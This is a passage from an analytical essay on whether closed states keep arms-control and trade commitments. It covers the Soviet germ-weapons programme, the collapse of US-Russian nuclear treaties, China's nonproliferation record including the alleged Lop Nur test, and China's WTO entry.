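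The INF Treaty is weaker evidence of how a state behaves when its political system stays unchanged. By the time the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its missiles under the treaty, it had held competitive elections and its press was criticising the government. The period from 1972 to 1985, when there were neither reforms nor inspectors, better shows what a closed state does under limits.

### A ban with no means of checking

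Satellite photographs can show a laboratory but not what it is used for. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and staff can clean the equipment before inspectors arrive. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors in 1972 anyway. The United States signed the ban without inspections because it had little to lose. Nixon had renounced germ weapons in November 1969, after a review in which advisers judged them of little use to a country with nuclear arms.

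Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty required no declarations and created neither an inspectorate nor an equivalent of the Standing Consultative Commission.

The Soviet leadership decided to enlarge its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty in 1972 and before it came into force in 1975. It created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did make some, but its institutes also worked on weapons, alongside older military laboratories. Former officials estimate that the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, across dozens of sites. The decision to enlarge it came so early that a gradual loss of faith in the treaty can't explain it.

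### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and the US government made this suspicion public in 1980. The KGB had taken the hospital records, and nobody outside the country could establish the cause.

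Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised Nixon's government to give up germ weapons, found the official account plausible in the 1980s after talking to Soviet doctors. He could test it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out how the germs had entered the victims' bodies and where the victims had been.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, and the damage around the victims' lungs showed that they had inhaled the germs. The team interviewed families and survivors, used surviving lists of the dead, and mapped where each person had lived and worked. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the military laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that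 direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Contaminated meat would have caused cases wherever people had bought it. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994 and concluded that the laboratory had released the germs into the air.

By then insiders had exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an effort much larger than Western agencies had imagined. The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev privately in 1990, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts denied everything, but what the experts saw strengthened their suspicions. In 1992 Biopreparat's former deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account.

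President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty, and he ordered it closed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

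Meanwhile, BWC members began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add the verification the treaty lacked. States would declare relevant facilities, receive visits and face investigations on request. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. US negotiators argued that the visits would probably miss a determined cheater while exposing American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and in this case the state that refused inspection was a democracy.

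### Did visibility make the difference?

R Street infers from the Soviet case that a formal limit is dangerous where others cannot detect violations, because it restrains only the side that complies. The contrast with the missile agreements seems to support the first half of this inference. Moscow kept the limits on missile launchers, which were easy to see, but cheated from the start on the biological weapons ban, which it could violate in laboratories that were harder to observe. But the agreements also differed in other ways, and two cases aren't enough to separate the possible causes.

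The strongest alternative explanation is that the missile agreements required little of the Soviet Union. SALT I froze launchers at about the number it had already built or begun, and did not limit warheads. Soviet long-range warheads roughly quadrupled between 1972 and 1985 as the military fitted several to each missile. The ABM Treaty limited the missile defences each side could deploy but did not restrict most research. Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, claims that Moscow "barely slowed" its work on missile defences. The BWC, by contrast, required the Soviet Union to abandon a whole class of weapon.

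This explains much of the Soviet record on missiles, but not why Moscow scrapped launchers and disarmed submarines. It is also partly a result of what satellites could see. The negotiators limited launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count only launchers. A stricter agreement would have needed inspectors, whom Moscow refused to admit.

Soviet leaders may also have valued germ weapons more than the Americans did. Prominent scientists, including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded them that genetic engineering would soon produce new weapons and that the country had fallen behind. A weapons programme also brought money to Soviet biology, which had suffered for decades under the state-backed pseudoscience of Trofim Lysenko. The gain from cheating was therefore higher than American planners assumed when they signed a treaty they could not verify. But military value alone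 cannot explain why the Soviet Union broke the germ weapons ban and kept the missile limits, since its generals valued nuclear missiles at least as highly.

Several former Soviet officials have said that they assumed the United States was cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a historian who had helped to negotiate SALT, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief, with the FBI using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American germ-weapons programme. If he is right, the deception backfired. It is difficult to know how much the reports mattered, because officials who broke a treaty have an obvious reason to say that they thought the other side had broken it first. The explanation also depends on what Moscow could see. Its satellites could count American silos, so no double agent could have convinced it that there were another five hundred, but it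 had no comparable way to check American laboratories.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the main evidence against a simple version of the visibility argument, because Moscow built it even though it was as visible as any silo. Visibility made punishment possible, but the Americans still had to be willing to impose it. Between 1972 and 1985, an unreformed Soviet government kept visible limits that required it to give up fairly little, broke one when a legal radar site would have cost more, and ignored the biological weapons ban, which nobody could check.

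Gorbachev's political opening did not by itself stop the hidden biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union kept the missile limits, which American inspectors were checking at the gates of Votkinsk from 1988, but Biopreparat continued to violate the biological weapons ban, which other states could not check. Perhaps Gorbachev did not fully control the programme, or feared that confessing would wreck his relations with the West.

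The United States voiced suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 and formally accused Moscow of breaking the BWC in 1984, though it lacked proof and underestimated the scale of the Soviet programme. R Street therefore overstates the surprise when it writes that the complying countries "never saw the defection coming". The United States had also given up its biological weapons more than two years before it signed the treaty, so the treaty did not cause the gap between the two programmes, though it may have kept the United States from restarting its own. R Street overstates this effect when it suggests that the treaty held back the honest side.

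### How the missile treaties ended

The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, months after signing the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut deployed long-range weapons and added inspections. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations. The ABM Treaty was the first of the older agreements to end, when the United States withdrew from it.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty because he wanted to build defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. The treaty ended six months later. Bush broke no rule. Finke notes that the treaty let a party withdraw if it named the extraordinary events that had caused it to do so. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented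 them as an answer to American missile defences. The United States held competitive elections and still left a treaty that its new president thought obsolete.

Russia broke the INF Treaty while remaining a member. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as its text provided. Some years later Russia began testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. American officials said it flew beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. They raised the issue with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. It later displayed one and claimed its range was just under the limit. It also accused the Americans of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

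The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department's next compliance report accused Russia of failing to comply with nine agreements. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, criticized the report for offering little evidence and for appearing while Washington was itself dismantling arms control. Because the American intelligence was secret, the charge was harder for outsiders to judge, although NATO governments that had seen the classified material endorsed it. The allies had more difficulty responding to the missile than detecting it. Five years of accusations had not stopped its deployment, and leaving the treaty freed Russia from its limits as well.

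New START, signed in 2010, was the last agreement to limit the US and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on a missile they chose, which satellites could not do. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them.

In February 2023 Putin suspended the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), one of the reasons Russia gave was a Western effort to bring about its "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped exchanging data. Washington called the suspension "legally invalid". According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*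 (2025), the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, and ceasing to share the signals that missiles transmit during test flights. The United States kept to the limits on weapons and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

Russia had kept to the treaty's numerical limits, as far as anyone could tell, but had removed the means of checking them. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports the State Department's view that the missing inspections and data weakened its ability to verify the warhead limit. Satellite images could still show the number of silos and submarines, but not whether a missile carried one warhead or several. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls the treaty after 2023 "a hollow shell". He wants any successor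 to focus on inspections and information exchange rather than on numbers.

The BWC remains in force and still has no inspectors. American compliance reports in the early 2020s concluded that Russia has an offensive germ-weapons programme, which Russia denies. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running such a programme in Ukraine and became the first member of the treaty to take a formal complaint to the Security Council. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, most of the other Council members abstained, and the complaint went no further.

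### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that Russia and the United States keep to its main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. There were reports of talks about an informal six-month understanding, but the American official Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

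Russia and the United States could both add warheads to existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia might move ahead in a race to add warheads. Russian officials express the same fear about the United States. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said in July that the treaty had lapsed because Washington wanted to be free to use its spare capacity, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). By August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant for *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

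According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the two countries have no agreed limits and no talks about new ones for the first time since the 1970s. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents survive, and the two governments still warn each other before missile launches.

In November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised talks on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own.

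The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a voluntary ceiling for all three countries at New START's old figure of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept this ceiling because it may not have to give up any missiles to comply. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loads every launcher it has.

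## China's entry into the nuclear non-proliferation rules

For more than two decades China refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. China qualified as one of the five because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964, but Beijing denounced the treaty as discriminatory and called it a scheme by Washington and Moscow to protect their nuclear monopoly. In the 1960s Chinese officials argued that peace would be safer if more socialist countries had the bomb.

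According to American officials and A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s. China denies helping Pakistan build weapons. But when Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the papers it surrendered included a bomb design with Chinese text, which it had bought from Khan's smuggling network.

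By 2004 China had joined most of the agreements that restrict nuclear trade. The Communist Party had ruled throughout, without competitive elections or independent courts. China's economic policy and its relations with the United States had changed a great deal.

### Twenty years of joining

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in January 1984. Membership rests on a treaty but required little of China, because nuclear-armed members choose which of their own sites to open to inspectors. China also said it would require safeguards on its future nuclear exports, meaning IAEA inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It was planning nuclear power stations and wanted foreign reactors. In 1985 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, but Congress blocked American exports until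 the president could certify that China was not helping other countries build bombs, which no president did for more than twelve years.

China acceded to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 9 March 1992 (Kan 2015, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress). Western governments had shunned Beijing since the army killed protesters there in 1989. France had announced in 1991 that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside it. The NPT is binding, but it let China keep its nuclear weapons. It restricted China's exports, because members may not help other states get nuclear weapons and may sell them reactors or nuclear fuel only under safeguards.

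China's promises about missiles had no legal force. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a set of voluntary guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese firms in 1991 for missile sales to Pakistan and lifted them in 1992, after China promised to follow the guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in 1993 and lifted those after a joint statement in October 1994. The two sides may still have disagreed about what China had promised. According to a Senate report cited by Kan, China had accepted the guidelines but not the attached list of controlled items. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in August 2002 it published a control list.

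The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. China signed it in September 1996, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. A signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose, but the CTBT cannot take effect until more states ratify it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in April 1997, is a binding treaty with the strictest checks of the group. Members declare their chemical plants and admit international inspectors. China accepted these terms, although Coe and Vaynman argue that closed states have more to hide from inspectors. A commercial chemical plant reveals much less about an army than a missile base does. China also gained from joining, because its chemical companies avoided trade restrictions on non-members and Japan became obliged to destroy the chemical shells its army had abandoned in China in the Second World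 War.

| Commitment | Year | Form | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA membership | 1984 | Treaty | Civilian sites that China offers |
| NPT | 1992 | Treaty | Safeguarded exports, but not China's weapons |
| Missile exports | 1992, 1994, 2000 | Pledges | Only what foreign intelligence can find |
| No help to uninspected nuclear sites | May 1996 | Pledge | Only what foreign intelligence can find |
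| Test ban | 1996 | Signature, not ratified | Tremors and radioactive traces; no on-site inspection yet |
| Chemical weapons ban | 1997 | Treaty | Declared plants, and suspected sites on request |
| No new nuclear projects in Iran | October 1997 | Pledge | Foreign intelligence, and inspections in Iran |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2004 | Membership of a voluntary group | What members report to one another |

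### Five thousand magnets

In 1994 and 1995 a state-owned Chinese company sold about 5,000 ring magnets to Khan's laboratory at Kahuta in Pakistan. The magnets were custom-made for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the uranium needed for a bomb from the rest. A magnet at the top steadies the spinning rotor without contact, so friction does not destroy it. Kahuta was closed to IAEA inspectors.

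American intelligence agencies discovered the sale, and *The Washington Times* made it public in February 1996. The magnets had cost Pakistan only about $70,000, but a 1994 American law required the US Export-Import Bank to stop financing American exports to any country whose government had wilfully helped another to build a bomb. The Clinton administration told the bank to hold up new loans for business in China while it decided whether to impose this penalty, which put deals worth some $10 billion in doubt. Cutting off the financing would also have hurt American exporters.

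Chinese leaders told American officials that they had not known about the sale. On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it had no evidence of wilful help by the Chinese government and would not impose sanctions. The next day China publicly promised not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities.

The leaders' claim that they had not known about the sale was convenient, because the penalty under the law depended on what they knew, but it may have been true. The company earned the money from the sale, while the government and other Chinese businesses would have borne the penalty. Threatening the government could therefore deter the next such sale only if the government controlled its companies. China had very little export-control law at the time. It issued rules on nuclear exports in September 1997 and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, in June 1998. After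 that, a company that made an unlicensed sale broke Chinese law, and Beijing could less easily blame a gap in its rules.

China didn't stop helping Pakistan at once. Kan quotes an American intelligence report that called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, after the pledge. By 2003 the agencies said only that they could not rule out continued contacts. The softer wording suggests that China was supplying less, but Pakistan also needed less by then, since it had tested its own weapons in May 1998.

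### Iran and the summit of 1997

China had supplied Iran with small research reactors and was planning to build it a plant that would turn uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. In October 1997, shortly before President Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington, China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It dropped the plant and said it would finish only two minor projects. President Bill Clinton then certified China's non-proliferation record, and the 1985 US-China nuclear cooperation agreement took effect in 1998. In 2007, the reactor builder Westinghouse signed contracts for four nuclear power units in China.

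China's promise not to sell Iran the plant is better evidence of constraint than its accession to the NPT, because Iran was a willing customer and the plant would have been legal under safeguards. The promise delayed Iran but did not stop it. Iranian engineers later built the plant themselves, apparently from Chinese designs.

### Pressure, status or interest

Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), gives American diplomacy much of the credit for these changes. Washington threatened sanctions, offered civilian nuclear trade and satellite launches, and raised the subject repeatedly. The dates in Kan's report fit Medeiros's account. China issued its first nuclear export rules seven weeks before the 1997 summit. It published its missile controls in August 2002, two months before Jiang was due to meet President George W. Bush, and controls on biological equipment eleven days before that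 meeting. Still, Beijing may have been holding back decisions it meant to take anyway, to get something in return.

Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) argues that arms-control talks also changed Chinese policy because diplomats who spent years in them absorbed some of their colleagues' assumptions, and because leaders wanted other countries to see China as a responsible power. Ann Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) likewise stresses what China learned as a member of international organisations. Johnston relies heavily on the nuclear test ban, because nobody paid China to sign it or threatened sanctions if it refused. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so Chinese weapon designers had less data to use. On his account, Beijing signed because it did not want to be the state that blocked a treaty most of the world supported.

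China's interests had also changed. In the 1960s it was poor and isolated and faced two hostile superpowers. By the 1990s it was trading with the West and negotiating to enter the World Trade Organization, and new nuclear states in Asia were more likely to threaten it than to help it. Even the test ban may have been a smaller sacrifice than Johnston suggests. China kept testing weapons throughout the negotiations, held its last acknowledged test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium the next day. By then it had probably learned what it needed for its next generation of warheads.

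Chinese records from before each American demand would help distinguish these explanations, but few are open. If officials had already decided to drop a sale, American pressure affected only the timing of the announcement. If diplomats argued for restraint in private, when no foreigner could reward them for it, that would support Johnston's explanation. Another test is whether China's restraint lasted after it received the reward. China does not seem to have begun a major nuclear project in Iran in the years after 1998, although Washington could no longer offer the cooperation agreement as a reward. But sanctions remained a threat, so continued pressure could also explain this restraint.

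China gave up nuclear projects in Iran, a minor partner at the time, but kept building reactors in Pakistan, its closest ally against India. The same diplomats dealt with both countries, and Washington pressed China about both. If Chinese officials had come to believe in non-proliferation for its own sake, the two records should have been more alike. American pressure probably did change Chinese exports, but mostly where China had little to lose. Concern for status explains China's signing of the test-ban treaty better than it explains the export record.

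### Reactors and missile parts

The countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on common rules for nuclear exports. One rule requires full-scope safeguards, meaning a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to the IAEA, not only the imported reactor. Pakistan does not meet this requirement. On 5 May 2004, just before the group decided on China's application to join, China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The group exempted the reactor because the contract came before China's membership.

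China later agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma and said its earlier arrangements with Pakistan covered them. The United States and other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group disputed this, but the group cannot punish members, and both reactors now produce electricity. The IAEA inspects them, so they are a poor source of material for bombs. The US case against China was weaker because in 2008 Washington had persuaded the group to exempt India, its own partner and another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT.

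Missile technology was harder to control. Kan describes a shift from shipping whole missiles to selling parts and giving technical help, which outsiders find harder to identify. Between 2009 and the end of 2014, the Obama administration sanctioned Chinese companies and individuals 18 times. It sanctioned Karl Lee, a trader whom American officials accused of repeatedly supplying Iran's missile programme, more than once. In 2014 a State Department official still described China's economy as the "primary source of supply" for the technology Iran and North Korea were seeking.

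It is unclear how many of these sales the government approved. The head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency told senators in 2004 that Chinese companies had acted without the government's knowledge "in some cases", which implies that the government knew about others. China's manufacturing was also growing fast, so more Chinese machine parts would have ended up in foreign missiles even if government policy had stayed the same. But Lee's trade was public knowledge for years, and a government with China's police powers could have stopped it.

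### An arsenal without a ceiling

The NPT obliges its nuclear-armed members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no limit on their weapons. China kept a small arsenal for decades after joining. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that Chinese leaders have sized the force since the 1960s according to which country they considered their main adversary, and that it has more than doubled since 2019 as they planned against the United States. On this account, China complied with the treaty in those earlier decades, but the treaty was not the reason its arsenal stayed small.

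Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. They think at most 34 were deployed with missiles or submarines and the rest were in storage. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) assigns 409 warheads to intercontinental missiles, 100 to shorter-range missiles, 72 to submarines, 20 to bombers, and the remaining 19 to weapons still entering service. China has built 320 silos for one type of missile alone, and has probably made only about half of the warheads it will eventually put in them.

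The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. It also found that production slowed in 2024 but gave no reason, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. At the 2025 rate of about 20 a year, China would have about 720 warheads at the end of 2030. Reaching 1,000 would take about 76 a year. President Trump predicted that China will "catch us within 10 years", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons 'hot and heavy'*. To match the American stockpile of roughly 3,700 in that time, China would have to add more than 300 warheads a year. Kristensen and Korda expect China's stockpile to remain much smaller than the American or Russian one, though China may have as many intercontinental missiles as either country by the end of the decade.

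This expansion has made the test ban a greater constraint on China, because new warhead designs are easier to trust after a full-scale test. China's last known test was in 1996. Unless it has tested in secret since then, it has kept to the moratorium despite the same change of interests that led it to give up its small arsenal.

### A tremor near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020 and was also preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT. He alleged that China hid its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first time the United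 States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT).

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Trump had announced the previous October that American tests would resume "on an equal basis" with those of other countries, so Washington had a reason to want such a finding, though that does not make the finding false.

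The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, has built a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions by their tremors, sounds and radioactive traces. In an initial response the same day, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd wrote that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. American officials then gave an exact time and a magnitude of 2.75. In a second statement (2026), Floyd confirmed "two very small seismic events" twelve seconds apart. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far below that level, and Floyd said the data could not establish their cause.

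Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, saw "very little possibility" that the tremor was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He relied on data from a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that looks for nuclear tests, examined the same signal. Explosions push outwards in all directions, so they produce strong compression waves and weaker sideways ones, and the signal had that pattern. But some earthquakes look similar when only one good station records them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

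Decoupling could explain why the instruments detected so little. Liang cites a US National Academies study that found a cavity in hard rock, like the rock at Lop Nur, might make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton explosion would then register as 10 to 20 tons. The study also said that a tester could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work. Explosions under 100 tons can help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and larger ones can help improve designs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Pentagon believes China is seeking warheads below 10 kilotons, so China may have a use for such data.

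The two sides may also disagree about what the ban covers. Liang writes that all the negotiators understood it to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. In NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), Jeffrey Lewis says that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits very small ones.

The public evidence does not establish that China tested, but it does not rule out small tests. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by visiting the site to look for fresh drilling and radioactive gas. The treaty allows such visits only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States.

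The US and China have begun to discuss an informal substitute. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that officials talked in 2026 about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. According to one source, the Chinese side raised the idea first, and the US would be open to discussing visits to test sites as well. China still refuses any talks that could limit its buildup.

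## China in the World Trade Organization

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001. Many American politicians expected membership to change how the Communist Party ruled, which nobody had expected of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when China joined it. The WTO administers treaties in which each member promises to keep its tariffs below agreed ceilings and, with some exceptions, to treat all other members alike. Any member can bring a complaint against another before a tribunal in Geneva.

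### What Washington predicted

In 2000 the US Congress was deciding whether to grant China permanent normal trade relations, which would end the yearly review of the low tariffs already applied to Chinese goods. China could join the WTO either way, but if Congress refused, American companies would miss many of the benefits. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, called China's entry the best opportunity to change the country since President Nixon first went there in the 1970s.

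Clinton expected American exports to grow because many Chinese tariffs would fall by half or more within five years. The United States only had to keep its market as open as it already was. He also expected China to become more of a market economy. Private firms made up only about a third of the economy, and state-owned firms received 80 per cent of business lending, but he thought few of the state-owned firms would survive foreign competition.

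Clinton based his political prediction on his economic one. State workplaces had provided housing, schools and clinics as well as wages, which gave the Party a hold over the people who depended on them. He predicted that the Party would lose that hold as workers left for private employers, and that people who had gained economic freedom would "demand a greater say". He thought the internet would help, and joked that trying to control it was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

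Clinton was less sure of political change than his critics now suggest. In the same speech, he said that membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, he had asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't." In *U.S. Trade Policy and the Trading System*, his trade representative, Barshefsky (2000), made the narrower argument that the agreement would make it harder for hardliners to isolate the Chinese public from foreign ideas.

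Grant Aldonas, who advised the Senate on trade during the final negotiations, denies that anyone set out to change China's politics. In *The WTO and the Rule of Law in China* (2023), he argues that the negotiators were guided by commercial considerations and that any gain in personal freedom was incidental. The terms of entry support him, since they contain no promise of elections or free speech. But Clinton told Congress that membership would encourage political change in China, in order to win votes, and the Party took this hope seriously and joined intending to prevent it. According to Gao's *China's Changing Perspective on the WTO*, President Jiang Zemin told ministers and provincial governors in February 2002 that Washington hoped to bring about political liberalisation through economic liberalisation, and that China should keep a clear head and pursue its own aims.

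### The terms of entry

China applied in July 1986 to resume its place in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the WTO later replaced. The negotiations took 15 years and continued despite the Beijing killings of 1989, NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Tu (2026) writes in *China, the WTO, and the limits of autonomous opening up* that China accepted most of the other side's demands and could adjust only details, such as individual tariff rates.

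China's average tariff fell from about 17 per cent before it joined the WTO to 10 per cent afterwards. China also let private companies import and export, which only state firms and some foreign firms had been free to do before, and opened parts of banking, insurance and other services. Tan (2021) reports in *How the WTO Changed China* that a new agency reviewed more than 21,000 technical standards, abolished about 1,400 and revised over 9,000 to bring them into line with WTO rules.

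WTO's *Protocol on the Accession of the People's Republic of China* added obligations that most members do not have.

| Obligation | What it meant | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Transitional review | Other members examined China's progress | Yearly for eight years, with a final review by the tenth |
| Special safeguards | Members could restrict a surge of Chinese goods more easily than a surge from elsewhere | Until 2008 for textiles and 2013 for other goods |
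| Non-market treatment | Members could disregard Chinese prices in dumping cases | Fifteen years, as China understood it |
| Technology transfer | Officials could not make foreign investors hand over technology as the price of approval | Permanent |
| Export taxes | China had to abolish them on all but 84 products | Permanent |

Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal price at home, and an importing country may add a duty to cover the difference. Under non-market treatment, if investigators decide that the state distorts Chinese prices, they can use the price in another country instead. For example, if a Chinese factory sells a bicycle for $100 at home and $95 abroad, the difference is $5. If investigators instead use a price of $140 from another country, the difference becomes $45, and the exporter faces a much higher duty.

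China believed this treatment would end in December 2016, because under the protocol the clause allowing it expired after 15 years. The United States and the European Union continued it, arguing that China had still not become a market economy. China complained to the WTO about both. According to Gao, a leaked draft showed that the panel hearing the case against the EU had sided with the Europeans. China suspended that case in 2019 and let it lapse a year later. China stayed in the WTO even though it thought its partners had broken a promise.

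### Why reformers in Beijing wanted outside rules

China could have cut its tariffs without signing anything, and had begun to do so. Tu, who heads a WTO research institute in Beijing, explains why reformers preferred to bind themselves. Each reform hurt some ministry or industry, which then bargained for an exemption. Once China had promised other countries it would reform, the commerce ministry could reply that these were WTO rules and China had to follow them. This made reform easier to push through. It also made reform harder to undo, which Tu describes as locking in China's move towards markets. Jiang made a similar point when he told officials that WTO rules would help to "constrain China's policy and govern the government".

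Tu's evidence is mostly a comparison with what came later. China now opens its markets without a treaty to guide it or foreigners to satisfy, and he thinks the results have been modest. In the pilot free-trade zones he visited, officials were working hard but achieving little. But Tu is a committed supporter of opening up, and much else has changed since 2001, including how welcome Chinese exports are abroad. The opposition that reformers faced at the time is better evidence for lock-in. Carmakers had petitioned Jiang for more protection, and powerful ministries resented losing control of industrial policy, but the reformers prevailed, at least for a while.

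Tan shows that WTO membership affected different parts of the Chinese state differently. The central government had signed the agreement and had to defend its conduct in Geneva, so it rewrote laws on customs, patents, copyright and product quality. By 2003 about 70 per cent of American firms surveyed in China said that reform had greatly improved their business climate. Provinces and cities did not answer to the WTO directly. Some opened their markets, but Anhui gave state support to favoured firms on the model of South Korea's car exporters, and the prefecture of Yanbian cut off electricity to cement works it considered too small.

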